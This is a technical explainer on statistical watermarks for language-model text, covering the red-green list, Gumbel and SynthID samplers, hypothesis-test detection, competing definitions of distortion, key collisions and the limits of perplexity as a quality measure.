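# Text watermarks: how the trade-off between output quality and detection is measured and what has been proved about it

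## How a text watermark is written and detected

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words, which readers can't see and which requires no hidden characters. When several words would do about equally well, a language model ordinarily chooses among them using a random number, but a watermarking model uses a number that depends on a secret key. Someone who holds the key can later check whether a text agrees with those numbers more often than expected by chance. Universities could use this test against plagiarism, platforms against mass-produced propaganda, and AI developers to keep machine text out of their training data.

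In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described a scheme he had designed at OpenAI for watermarking text. The engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype there, but OpenAI did not deploy it. Two months later Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) published a different method, the red-green list, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, presented SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic is now bringing a version of SynthID-Text to Claude. Its explanation, in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), is that the EU AI Act requires AI providers in the EU market to mark the text their systems generate from 2 August 2026.

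People disagree about how much watermarking reduces output quality. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a blog post of August 2026, denies that there is any inherent trade-off. He argues that a model already draws each answer from a vast number of about equally good ones, so steering that choice changes nothing an ordinary user would notice. But Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, hold that the red-green list does degrade a model, because it alters the model's probabilities. These claims concern different schemes, and much also depends on whether one looks at the output under one fixed key or at its average over all keys. Mathematics can partly answer how much a model's output must change for detection to succeed. Papers usually report the loss of quality through perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is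 under some evaluating model), entropy or a strength setting, but it is not obvious that any of these measures how much the output has changed.

### Sampling, the key and the token scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Settings such as temperature may sharpen or flatten the result. An ordinary sampler draws a token at random from the final distribution, p, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

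The three watermarks below change only how each token is drawn and leave the network unchanged. Before each draw, a hash function takes the key and the last few tokens and returns a seed. A hash function always gives the same output for the same input, but without the key nobody can tell its outputs from random numbers. From the seed, the sampler computes a pseudorandom number, called the token score, for every token in the vocabulary. It then favours tokens with high scores, in a way that depends on the watermark.

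Schemes differ in how many preceding tokens enter the hash. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with one, and Dathathri and colleagues use four. A short window recurs often, and each time it produces the same scores, which favour the same words. A long window is fragile, because one edited token changes the scores at every later position whose window includes it. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Aaronson gave the rule of thumb that if someone is expected to change one word in K, the sequences should be as long as possible but shorter than K tokens.

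### The red-green list

Here each token's score is a single bit. The seed splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. In the simplest version, the sampler never picks a red token. This "hard" rule makes the watermark easy to detect but clearly damages the text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but with γ = 1/2 it would be on the red list half the time, and the sampler couldn't pick it.

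The "soft" rule that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token before the softmax. If G is the total probability that p gives to green tokens, the distribution under key k becomes

q_k(x) = p(x)·e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)G) for green tokens, and

q_k(x) = p(x) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)G) for red ones.

If two tokens have probabilities p = (0.7, 0.3) and the second is green, setting δ = ln 2 doubles the second token's weight to 0.6. Dividing the weights by their sum, 1.3, gives q_k = (0.54, 0.46). With the colours swapped, q_k = (0.82, 0.18). The first token's probability averages 0.68 over the two colourings, not 0.7, so averaging over many keys does not quite remove the bias. When one token has nearly all the probability, adding δ to the other tokens' logits has little effect, so the soft rule still allows "Obama".

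### The Gumbel scheme

Aaronson's scheme gives each token a score U between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest U^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. With p = (0.7, 0.3) and U = (0.6, 0.9), the first token gets 0.6^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.48 and the second gets 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so the sampler outputs the second. An improbable token needs a score very close to 1 to be picked, because a small p makes the exponent large.

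Remarkably, the rule picks each token with exactly its original probability, if one averages over the scores. The proof takes a few lines. For a uniform U, the chance that U^(1/p) falls below x is x^p. The chance that all the rivals of token i fall below x is therefore x raised to the sum of their probabilities, which is 1 − p_i. Token i wins with probability

∫₀¹ p_i·x^(p_i − 1)·x^(1 − p_i) dx = p_i.

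The name comes from an equivalent form of the rule, which adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

The argument holds only if the scores behave like fresh random numbers at every step, so *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) limits the exactness to positions whose context window has not appeared before. The exactness also holds only on average, because once the key and the context are fixed, the sampler always outputs the same token.

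### SynthID's tournament

SynthID-Text uses m score functions, each of which gives every token a random bit g, 0 or 1. The sampler draws 2^m candidates from p, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first bit advances, with ties broken at random. The sampler then pairs the winners and compares their second bits, and so on until one token remains.

One round has a simple formula. Let G now stand for the green mass, the total probability of tokens with g = 1. A token with g = 1 beats every rival with g = 0 and half of its rivals with g = 1. A token with g = 0 can win only against others with g = 0, and then half the time. Adding up the cases, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, write the winner's distribution as

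q(x) = p(x)·(1 + g(x) − G).

With p = (0.7, 0.3) and bits (0, 1), the green mass is 0.3. The first token's probability falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the second's rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51. Bits (1, 0) give (0.91, 0.09), and equal bits leave p unchanged. All four bit patterns are equally likely, so the first token's average probability is (0.49 + 0.91 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.7. Like the Gumbel rule, a round therefore preserves p on average over the scores, though particular scores can change it considerably.

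The output of each round is the input to the next. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would take about a billion candidates per token, but an implementation can instead apply the formula to the whole vocabulary 30 times. Later rounds add less and less signal because each round reduces the freedom of choice left for the next. A variant with more than two competitors in each match marks the text more strongly but no longer preserves p even on average.

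### Detection as a hypothesis test

The detector recomputes the scores from the text and the key, then adds up the scores of the tokens that appear in the text. It uses this sum to test the null hypothesis that a person or another model wrote the text independently of the scores, against the alternative that the watermarking sampler produced it.

If the null hypothesis holds, the score of each token in the text is just a random draw, and the behaviour of the sum follows from the design of the scheme alone:

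| Sampler | Score of a token | What the detector adds up | Mean and variance per token without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list | green (1) or red (0) | number of green tokens | γ and γ(1 − γ) |
| Gumbel scheme | U between 0 and 1 | ln(1/(1 − U)) | 1 and 1 |
| SynthID | m bits | average of the bits | 1/2 and 1/(4m) |

The p-value of a text is the probability that unwatermarked text would reach a sum at least as high. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens when 9 would be expected by chance, which gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The detector flags a text when its sum passes a threshold. The threshold determines the false positive rate α, which is the probability of flagging unwatermarked text. The miss rate β is the probability of failing to flag watermarked text, and 1 − β is the detection power. A higher threshold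 lowers α and raises β.

Suppose the Gumbel scheme chooses every token of a 100-token text from two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Without the watermark, the sum has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and a threshold of 125 gives α of about 1%. With the watermark, the mean contribution per token rises from 1 to about 1.45, so the sum has a mean of about 145. A normal approximation then gives a miss rate of about 4%.

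Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with a small open model, OPT-1.3B, using γ = 1/2 and δ = 2. They set the threshold at four standard deviations above the mean, or about 128 green tokens, for a nominal α of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing text from its training data.

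The operator can guarantee the false-positive rate α in advance because the chosen token's score has a known distribution under the null hypothesis, whatever the text or model. Li and colleagues build their theory on this fact. Guaranteeing the false-negative rate β would require knowing how much freedom the model had at each step, which varies with the prompt. For this reason, the detector in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) returns either "watermarked" or "unknown", never "not watermarked".

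The guarantee on α assumes that the scores in a text are independent, but repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated sequence only once. SynthID-Text also handles repetition during generation, by switching the watermark off wherever it has already used the same context window.

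None of these tests uses p. A detector that needs only the key and the text is called model-free. Such a detector is useful because the probabilities depend on the prompt, which the person checking an essay almost never has, so even full access to the model would not recover them. Running a large model over every suspicious text is also expensive, and a company may want to let others run its detector without giving them the model. However, a model-free detector gives every token equal weight, including tokens that could not have carried any signal. Lattimore shows that even a rough substitute model, good enough to identify the nearly certain tokens, can greatly reduce the length of text needed for detection.

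### Entropy, KL divergence and total variation distance

Three quantities recur in the theory. All logarithms here are natural, and the unit is the nat.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. It is the average of −ln p(x) when x is drawn from p, or −Σ p(x) ln p(x). An even choice between two tokens has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Entropy is 0.61 for p = (0.7, 0.3), 0.06 for (0.99, 0.01), and zero when one token has probability 1.

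The KL divergence KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) measures how far the distribution q lies from p, as an average log-ratio. It is zero only if the two are equal. For the red-green example above, with p = (0.7, 0.3) and q_k = (0.54, 0.46), KL(q_k‖p) is 0.058 nats. Reversing the order changes the value, to KL(p‖q_k) = 0.054 nats. With a hard red list, q_k gives some tokens probability zero, so KL(p‖q_k) is infinite, while KL(q_k‖p) stays finite.

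Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all outcomes x and lies between 0 and 1. In the same example, the event "the second token appears" has probability 0.30 under p and 0.46 under q_k. No other event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.16.

Each of these distances can compare p with the distribution under one key or with the average over keys, and the two results can differ widely. In the Gumbel example, the scores (0.6, 0.9) make the second token certain, so q_k = (0, 1). Its total variation distance from p is 0.7, and KL(q_k‖p) is ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20. The average over all keys is p itself, so its distance from p is zero.

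### Why a predictable token carries no signal

In the Gumbel scheme, the probability that the chosen token's score V is at most x is exactly Σ p(a)·x^(1/p(a)), summed over all tokens a. Lattimore takes this formula from earlier work. Without a watermark, V is uniform with mean 0.5. If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the watermark raises the mean to 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the mean is 0.507. If one token has probability 1, the formula reduces to x, the same uniform distribution as without a watermark, so the score gives the detector no evidence.

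A sampler that preserves p on average cannot add a signal where only one token is possible. If a token has probability 1 under p, its probabilities under the various keys must average to 1. No probability exceeds 1, so it must equal 1 under every key. The token therefore appears whatever its score, as it would if a person who knew the right word had written it. The soft red-green rule adds no signal there either, because the factor e^δ cancels when there is only one possible token. To create a signal, a sampler would have to take probability away from that token, as the hard red list does to "Obama".

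Ordinary text has many positions close to this limit. Aaronson's examples in the AXRP interview are a list of the first 200 primes and the unfinished sentence "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT assigned "hill" a probability above 99%. Anthropic gives the example "2 + 2 =" and expects computer code generally to carry less of the watermark than other writing. Aaronson was more hopeful about code when he answered a reader's question in August 2026, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing freely and can write a+b or b+a, and these small choices add up over a whole program.

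## What it means for a watermark to leave the output unchanged

The Gumbel scheme's next-token distribution equals the model's own distribution, p, when averaged over keys, but under any one key a single token is certain. Whether the scheme changes the model's output therefore depends on which of these two distributions is compared with p.

### Per-key and averaged distortion

Let D be any distance between distributions, such as KL divergence or total variation distance. The per-key distortion under key k is D(q_k, p), which is usually averaged over keys to give a single figure for the whole scheme. The averaged distortion is instead D(q̄, p), where q̄(x) is the mean of q_k(x) over keys. Here the distributions are averaged before they are compared with p, so excess probability under one key can cancel a shortfall under another. Both definitions apply to a single token or to a whole reply.

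For KL divergence, an exact identity links the two. Writing ln(q_k/p) as ln(q_k/q̄) + ln(q̄/p) and taking means gives

mean over k of KL(q_k‖p) = KL(q̄‖p) + I,

where I is the mean over k of KL(q_k‖q̄). This last term is the mutual information between key and output, which measures how much the output reveals about the key. If I is zero, the output is independent of the key and the key is useless to a detector. A detectable watermark therefore always has some per-key distortion, but its averaged distortion can be zero.

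The comparison below is for choosing one token from two candidates with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.3). For the red-green list, one candidate is green and δ = ln 2.

| Sampler | Total variation: per-key mean | Total variation: averaged | KL: per-key mean | KL: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list | 0.143 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| SynthID, one round | 0.105 | 0 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Gumbel scheme | 0.420 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |

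The red-green list is the only scheme that does not preserve p on average over keys, but under a typical key it stays much closer to p than the Gumbel scheme does.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, trace this contrast to what each scheme optimises. They look for the sampler that maximises the chosen token's expected score while keeping distortion below a limit ε. Limiting KL(q_k‖p) leads to the red-green list, while requiring KL(q̄‖p) = 0, with Gumbel-distributed scores, leads to the Gumbel scheme. They also prove that an optimal sampler with a limit only on q̄ must be deterministic, so under one key it always produces the same text for a given prompt.

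### A prompt with a hundred replies

Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely replies. The key selects one at random, the model returns it, and the detector flags only that reply.

The detector never misses the selected reply, so β = 0. Someone who writes without the key produces that reply with probability at most 1/100, so α = 1%. Averaged over keys, each reply still has probability 1/100, so the averaged distortion is zero. But under any one key, a single reply has probability 1, so the per-key KL divergence is ln(1/0.01) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats and the total variation distance is 0.99. Everyone who sends the prompt under that key gets the same reply every time.

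Suppose one of the hundred replies contains a serious error. Without the watermark, about 1% of users see it. The expected number of misled users is the same with the watermark, but one random draw determines every user's reply, so there is a 99% chance that nobody sees the error and a 1% chance that everybody does.

The most powerful watermarks generally work this way. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* that, for a given α and limit on averaged distortion, the lowest miss rate comes from a detector that flags at most the one reply the key selected. This detector needs the model and the prompt, so it is not model-free. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, also define distortion on the output distribution averaged over the shared randomness. A watermark can therefore be "distortion-free"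 in either paper's sense and still give everyone the same answer.

### One token, one text, many texts

Even among claims about the average over keys, "distortion-free" can mean three things.

- **One token:** averaged over fresh token scores, the sampler picks each token x with probability p(x), whatever p is.
- **One text:** averaged over keys, each complete reply has the probability that the original model gives it.
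- **Many texts:** averaged over keys, any number of replies under the same key have the joint distribution of independent draws from the original model.

Dathathri and colleagues call these single-token, single-sequence and K-sequence non-distortion, where K is the number of replies the guarantee covers. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms step-wise, weakly and strongly distortion-free.

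A sampler can match the model's distribution for each single token, averaged over keys, and still produce whole texts with very different probabilities. For example, a model might choose between A and B with equal probability at every step, while a Gumbel sampler hashes only the previous token. Under a fixed key, the previous token then determines the next one. Starting from A, the sampler can write only three texts: AAAA… with probability 1/2 over keys, and ABAB… and ABBB… with probability 1/4 each. The original model would write any particular ten-token continuation with probability 1/1,024.

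Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, produced this failure in Alpaca-7B by asking it for lists, such as 20 titles for a paper on watermarking, and hashing only the previous token. The same comma or line break precedes every item, so the hash kept producing the same scores and the lists collapsed into repetition. Hashing the previous four tokens helped a great deal, but the text was still sometimes noticeably repetitive.

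For this reason, Kuditipudi and colleagues deny that Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free. Wu and colleagues classify it as weakly distortion-free because they assume that the sampler keeps a record of the contexts it has used and never uses the same scores twice within a reply. The two groups agree on the mathematics but describe different versions of the scheme.

The hundred-replies watermark preserves the distribution of a single reply but not the joint distribution of two. Two independent draws would agree with probability 1/100, but under one key they always agree. The scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues has the same problem in its basic form. It replaces the hash with a long secret list of random numbers and uses the next number for each token. If the list is at least as long as the text, a single reply has exactly the right distribution, but the same prompt always gets the same reply.

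Kuditipudi and colleagues address this by starting each reply at a random place in the list. For N replies of T tokens to be almost indistinguishable from independent ones, the length of the list must be large compared with T·N², because any two replies might use overlapping parts of it. Ten replies of 100 tokens need a list well above 10,000 numbers, and a million replies of that length would need more than 10¹⁴. With a list of 10,000, a single computation of the test statistic for their most robust detector took about 3.2 seconds on a laptop, and the time grows in proportion to the length of the list. They nevertheless recommend a list of just 256 for practical use, having seen no noticeable effect on quality.

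A guarantee that a watermark leaves the output unchanged can cover one text, many texts, or any number in between. A sampler that remembers its contexts for K replies can reuse scores in reply K + 1, so its guarantee covers only K replies.

A watermark that is exact for many texts can still have a large per-key distortion. Suppose the key in the hundred-replies example made a new random selection for each request. The replies would look like independent draws to anyone without the key, but the key would fix the entire sequence in advance, and the per-key KL divergence would grow by 4.6 nats with every reply. Cryptographers use a slightly weaker property called undetectability, which allows differences that no efficient test can find without the key.

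### What happens when scores repeat

Wu and colleagues say a key collision occurs when the sampler uses the same token scores twice. Their main theorem is that, under key collisions, no detectable watermark can be distortion-free for many texts. If two draws from the same distribution p use the same scores, they look independent only if both come out as x with probability p(x)². The mean of q_k(x)² over keys must therefore equal p(x)². But the mean of q_k(x) must also equal p(x), so q_k(x) has zero variance. This means q_k(x) = p(x) under every key, which leaves no watermark to detect. In the hundred-replies example, the mean of q_k(x)² is 1/100 when it should be 1/10,000.

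The paper measures the resulting bias by the mean per-key total variation distance. For the Gumbel scheme this is 1 − Σp(x)², or 0.42 for p = (0.7, 0.3). The permute-reweight sampler places the tokens in random order along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then discards everything below 0.5 and doubles the probability that remains. Its distance in the same example is lower, at 0.30, because it leaves part of the choice to true randomness.

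Using many secret keys would make collisions rarer, but the detector would have to try them all. If each test has false positive rate α, M independent tests have a combined rate of 1 − (1 − α)^M. With α = 1% and 100 keys, the detector would flag 63% of unwatermarked texts. The paper concludes that the number of keys must stay finite and that collisions are therefore inevitable. This counting argument is rather weak, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ different four-token contexts. In practice, collisions happen because people send the same prompt and models repeat stock phrases. The paper also leaves open the possibility of generating unlimited keys.

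One experiment generated 100 summaries for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the mean perplexity of the watermarked and unwatermarked summaries for each prompt. Two unwatermarked runs differed by 0.30 on average. The difference from the unwatermarked model was 1.89 for the Gumbel scheme, 0.33 for a red-green list with δ = 0.5, 0.38 for permute-reweight, and 0.31 for a variant that mixes in more true randomness. But the extra randomness cut the detection rate from 95% to 41% at a false positive rate of 1%.

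### Skipping repeated contexts

The theorem applies only if the sampler watermarks both occurrences of a context. A sampler can avoid this by switching the watermark off at repeated contexts, as SynthID-Text does. *BiMark* (2025) describes how Hu and colleagues did this across replies too, by keeping a record of every context already watermarked. Their sampler never uses the same scores twice, so they could promise independence over many texts without contradicting the impossibility theorem.

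Skipping repeated context windows within a single reply usually has little effect on detection. *TextSeal2* (2026) found that in 1,024-token prose answers from the model Qwen3.5-9B, only 2.3% of positions were the second occurrence of a context window. Code is more repetitive. *Signature filtering* (2026) added skipping to the red-green list, with a window of eight tokens, and found little change in detection on ordinary web text. But on two sets of programming problems, skipping lowered the detection rate at every watermark strength tested, probably because too few positions were left to score.

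Skipping across replies weakens detection more. Different replies to one prompt share many phrases, and only one reply can carry the watermark at each shared context. The detector cannot identify the skipped positions without the other replies. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss by having Qwen2.5-7B answer 600 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark ten times each, in JSON, a structured format with labelled fields. When the replies shared a record of four-token contexts, only 53% of the scored positions in a reply carried the watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 28.6% of these replies, compared with 51.6% when the replies reused scores freely. Giving each of the ten replies its own key also made them independent, but detection fell to 33.1% because the detector had to test ten keys.

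Guo and colleagues approximate the strength of the evidence as proportional to the marked share times the square root of the length. A reply with a marked share of 53% would therefore have to be about 3.6 times as long as a fully marked one to give equally strong evidence. Their method forms each context from the last two tokens and two more that a hash function picks from the preceding 30. Different replies then share fewer contexts, which raises the marked share to 68%.

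In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues skipped repeated contexts only within a single reply. They accepted somewhat less variety between replies because remembering contexts for longer would weaken detection and require more computation.

### Testing the same prompt a thousand times

Sampling only one reply per prompt can hide a watermark's effect if that effect differs from prompt to prompt. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran two tests in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*. The first used 1,000 prompts with one reply each, and the second used 10 prompts with 1,000 replies each under a fixed key. The tasks were summarising news articles with BART and translating from Romanian to English with mBART. The hash window was two tokens.

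The second test averages a quality measure over the thousand replies to each prompt and takes the absolute difference from the unwatermarked model's average. The shift is the mean of these differences over the ten prompts. The row without a watermark gives the shift between two runs of the original model, which measures chance variation. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one, so a higher score is better.

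| Scheme | Perplexity, 1,000 prompts once | Perplexity shift, 10 prompts repeated | BLEU, 1,000 prompts once | BLEU shift, 10 prompts repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 6.39 | 0.18 | 20.2 | 0.12 |
| Red-green, δ = 0.5 | 6.52 | 0.11 | 20.6 | 0.52 |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 8.37 | 1.94 | 17.9 | 2.00 |
| SynthID, 20 rounds | 6.37 | 0.83 | 20.4 | 2.53 |
| Gumbel sampler with Kuditipudi's list | 6.19 | 2.00 | 20.5 | 2.41 |

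SynthID appears harmless in the first test, but when the prompts repeat, it shifts BLEU more than a strong red-green list does. The red-green list makes translations worse on average, with a BLEU of 17.9 in the first test. SynthID improves the output for some prompts and worsens it for others, so its shifts largely cancel over many prompts. Because the shift is an absolute difference, it counts improvements and declines alike. It measures how far a fixed key moves the answers to a particular prompt, but not whether the answers get worse.

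Ten prompts is also a very small sample. One red-green setting shows a smaller perplexity shift than the unwatermarked model does when compared with itself, which can only be chance. The two-token window causes more collisions than the four-token window Dathathri and colleagues use, but even a longer window cannot prevent them at the start of a reply, where a repeated prompt always gives the same context.

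The paper also proves that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when the same prompt recurs under a fixed key. Detection requires q_k to differ from p for some keys, and repetition magnifies that difference. The proof uses the overlap Σ√(p(x)·q_k(x)), which is 1 for equal distributions and below 1 otherwise. For m independent replies, the total variation distance is at least 1 minus the m-th power of this overlap. In the red-green example with p = (0.7, 0.3) and q_k = (0.54, 0.46), the overlap is 0.986, so about 330 repetitions raise the distance above 0.99. But the proof assumes that the replies are independent once the key is fixed. A sampler that stores earlier contexts violates this assumption, so the theorem does not rule out the remedy of Hu and colleagues.

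### Which distortion users encounter

A provider may use one key for months, so its users never see the average over keys. Wu and colleagues made this point in 2024 with the example of someone who dislikes an answer, asks for another and gets the same text again. On this view, zero distortion averaged over keys describes a hypothetical population of users who each have a different key.

The opposing argument is that a single key produces new scores for each new context. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) notes that averaging over keys and averaging over scores give the same result when every context is new. Someone who asks many different questions would sample something close to the average even if the provider never changed the key.

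For unrelated prompts, the 2025 benchmark supports this second argument. SynthID shifted perplexity by 0.83 on a typical repeated prompt. If such shifts are independent and go up as often as down, they should average about 0.03 over 1,000 prompts. The difference in the one-reply test was 0.02.

The argument fails when contexts recur, which happens more often than one might expect. Guo and colleagues tested the default watermark of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The watermark combines the Gumbel scheme with a four-token window and skips repeated contexts only within a single reply. They drew ten replies to each question from Qwen2.5-7B, as applications do when they take a majority vote or use disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions. The last column gives the chance that a correct majority answer has a larger share of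 the votes than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell gives the figure without the watermark, then the figure with it.

| Task and format | All ten replies identical | Majority answer correct | Vote share identifies correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% → 100% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| TriviaQA, with reasoning | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
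| TriviaQA, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
| GSM8K, plain | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

Longer reasoning does not solve the problem. Two replies can reason differently but write the same stock phrase just before their answers. If that phrase fills the hash window, the watermark uses identical scores to choose both answers. Guo and colleagues prove that the choices then agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between the two replies' distributions for the next token. If the different reasoning produces a distance of 0.16, the answers still agree at least 72% of the time. Adding a random string to each prompt does not prevent this, because the window before the answer contains only the stock phrase.

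Averaged distortion for a single text is therefore a fair measure for someone who asks varied questions and reads one answer to each. It leaves out the joint distribution of several answers to the same question, which matters to someone comparing them. Per-key distortion does not measure this either, because it can be large even when the answers are independent. For example, if the ten replies share a context record, they are exactly independent draws from the original model, even though the provider still uses only one key.

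Switching at random between two keys during generation, as in *TextSeal* (2026), is a partial remedy, and vLLM offers it as an option. At the default setting, which uses the second key 10% of the time, two replies that reach the same context still share their scores with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. On TriviaQA in JSON format, switching keys reduced the share of questions with ten identical replies from 99% to 12%. The vote share then identified correct answers 78% of the time, compared with 85% without a watermark.

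## Perplexity and other stand-ins for text quality

KL divergence and total variation distance measure how much a watermark changes a model's output, but not whether the text gets worse. The direct way to find out would be to ask people. In *Mark My Words*, a benchmark of watermarking schemes, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) call a diverse set of human raters ideal but impractical for a benchmark. Researchers would need new ratings for every scheme at every strength. A program cannot grade the text against an answer key either, because a short story or a product review has no single correct version. Most papers therefore use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute and should rise or fall with quality.

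Theorists also use stand-ins because, to prove a bound or optimise a sampler, they need a measure of quality loss that can be written in terms of token probabilities. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A sampler can therefore control the total by controlling each step, which it could not do with a reader's opinion of the finished text.

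### Perplexity and a bound on it

To compute perplexity, researchers give an evaluating model the prompt and the finished text and record the probability it assigns to each token of the text. They then average −ln of these probabilities and exponentiate. If a three-token text gets probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Researchers usually treat lower perplexity as better.

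Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the model OPT-2.7B to evaluate text from the smaller OPT-1.3B. With a green share of γ = 1/2, perplexity was 5.1 without a watermark, 5.4 at δ = 1, 6.2 at δ = 2, 9.1 at δ = 5 and 11.6 at δ = 10. They also proved an upper bound for a single token, with the original model as its own evaluator:

mean over k of Σ q_k(x)·(−ln p(x)) ≤ (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)·H(p).

Here H(p) is the entropy of p. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call these quantities perplexities, but they are logarithms of perplexities.

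The bound follows from the red-green formula for q_k, in which the divisor 1 + (e^δ − 1)G is at least 1. A token's probability is therefore at most p(x)·e^δ when it is green, which happens with probability γ, and at most p(x) when it is red. The average is at most p(x)·(1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). Multiplying by −ln p(x) and summing over tokens gives the bound.

At δ = 2 and γ = 1/2, the factor is 1 + 6.39 × 0.5 ≈ 4.2. This factor multiplies the logarithm of perplexity, so the bound allows perplexity to rise to its 4.2th power. For p = (0.7, 0.3) with one token green, the watermark raises perplexity from 1.84 to 2.02. The bound is about 13, but even a sampler that always picked the less likely token would reach only 3.33. In the OPT experiment, perplexity rose from 5.1 to 6.2, while the bound would permit about 930. That comparison is rough because one model wrote the text and another evaluated it.

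The bound is so loose because its derivation leaves out the divisor. The green tokens' total probability, G, averages γ over keys, so the average divisor equals the factor of 4.2 and would cancel most of it. The theorem shows that perplexity can't grow without limit at a fixed δ, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the increase or limit how far perplexity might fall.

### Lower perplexity despite distortion

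Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean that the text has improved or stayed close to the original distribution. Suppose a model assigns two tokens the probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4), and a sampler always chooses the first. Compared with sampling from p, the average of −ln p(x) falls from 0.67 to −ln 0.6 = 0.51, so perplexity falls from 1.96 to 1.67. But the output no longer varies, and its distribution has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from p.

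An identity explains the discrepancy. If the original model is the evaluator, then

change in log-perplexity = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p).

Distortion raises log-perplexity through the first term, the KL divergence, but a loss of entropy lowers it. In the example, the divergence adds 0.51 nats and the lost entropy subtracts 0.67, so log-perplexity falls. Cai and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it is zero only when the distributions are equal, whereas distortion can lower log-perplexity.

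The two effects can also cancel exactly. In the earlier example of a prompt with 100 equally likely replies, a sampler that always returned the same reply would leave perplexity, computed over whole replies, at 100, even though the KL divergence is 4.6 nats.

Perplexity also misses per-key distortion when a study averages over enough keys. For any score f(x) that grades one text at a time, including a similarity score or a judge's rating, the mean over keys of Σ q_k(x)·f(x) equals Σ q̄(x)·f(x), so the average score depends only on q̄, the distribution averaged over keys. With p = (0.7, 0.3), the Gumbel scheme has a mean per-key divergence of 0.61 nats but leaves the expected log-perplexity unchanged. Testing many unrelated prompts under one key hides the distortion in much the same way, as the benchmark with repeated prompts showed for SynthID.

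### The evaluating model and repetitive text

In practice the evaluator is usually a different, larger model. If its distribution is r, the expected log-perplexity is H(q) + KL(q‖r), which depends on the distance from r, not from the original model p. Two watermarks that distort p equally can therefore change perplexity in opposite directions, depending on whether they shift the text towards or away from text to which r assigns high probability.

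Published results for the same scheme can therefore conflict. *Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025) lists several papers that found almost no increase in perplexity. One of them introduced ATW, a watermark that leaves predictable tokens alone and biases the others according to the meaning of the preceding text. With LLaMA-13B as the evaluator, ATW's perplexities matched those of unwatermarked text and were lower than those of red-green variants. But *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator and found that ATW had the highest perplexity of twelve watermark settings, at 11.10 against 10.46 for the red-green list. The generating models and settings may have differed too, so the evaluator may not be the whole explanation. Either way, perplexity figures from different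 papers are hard to compare.

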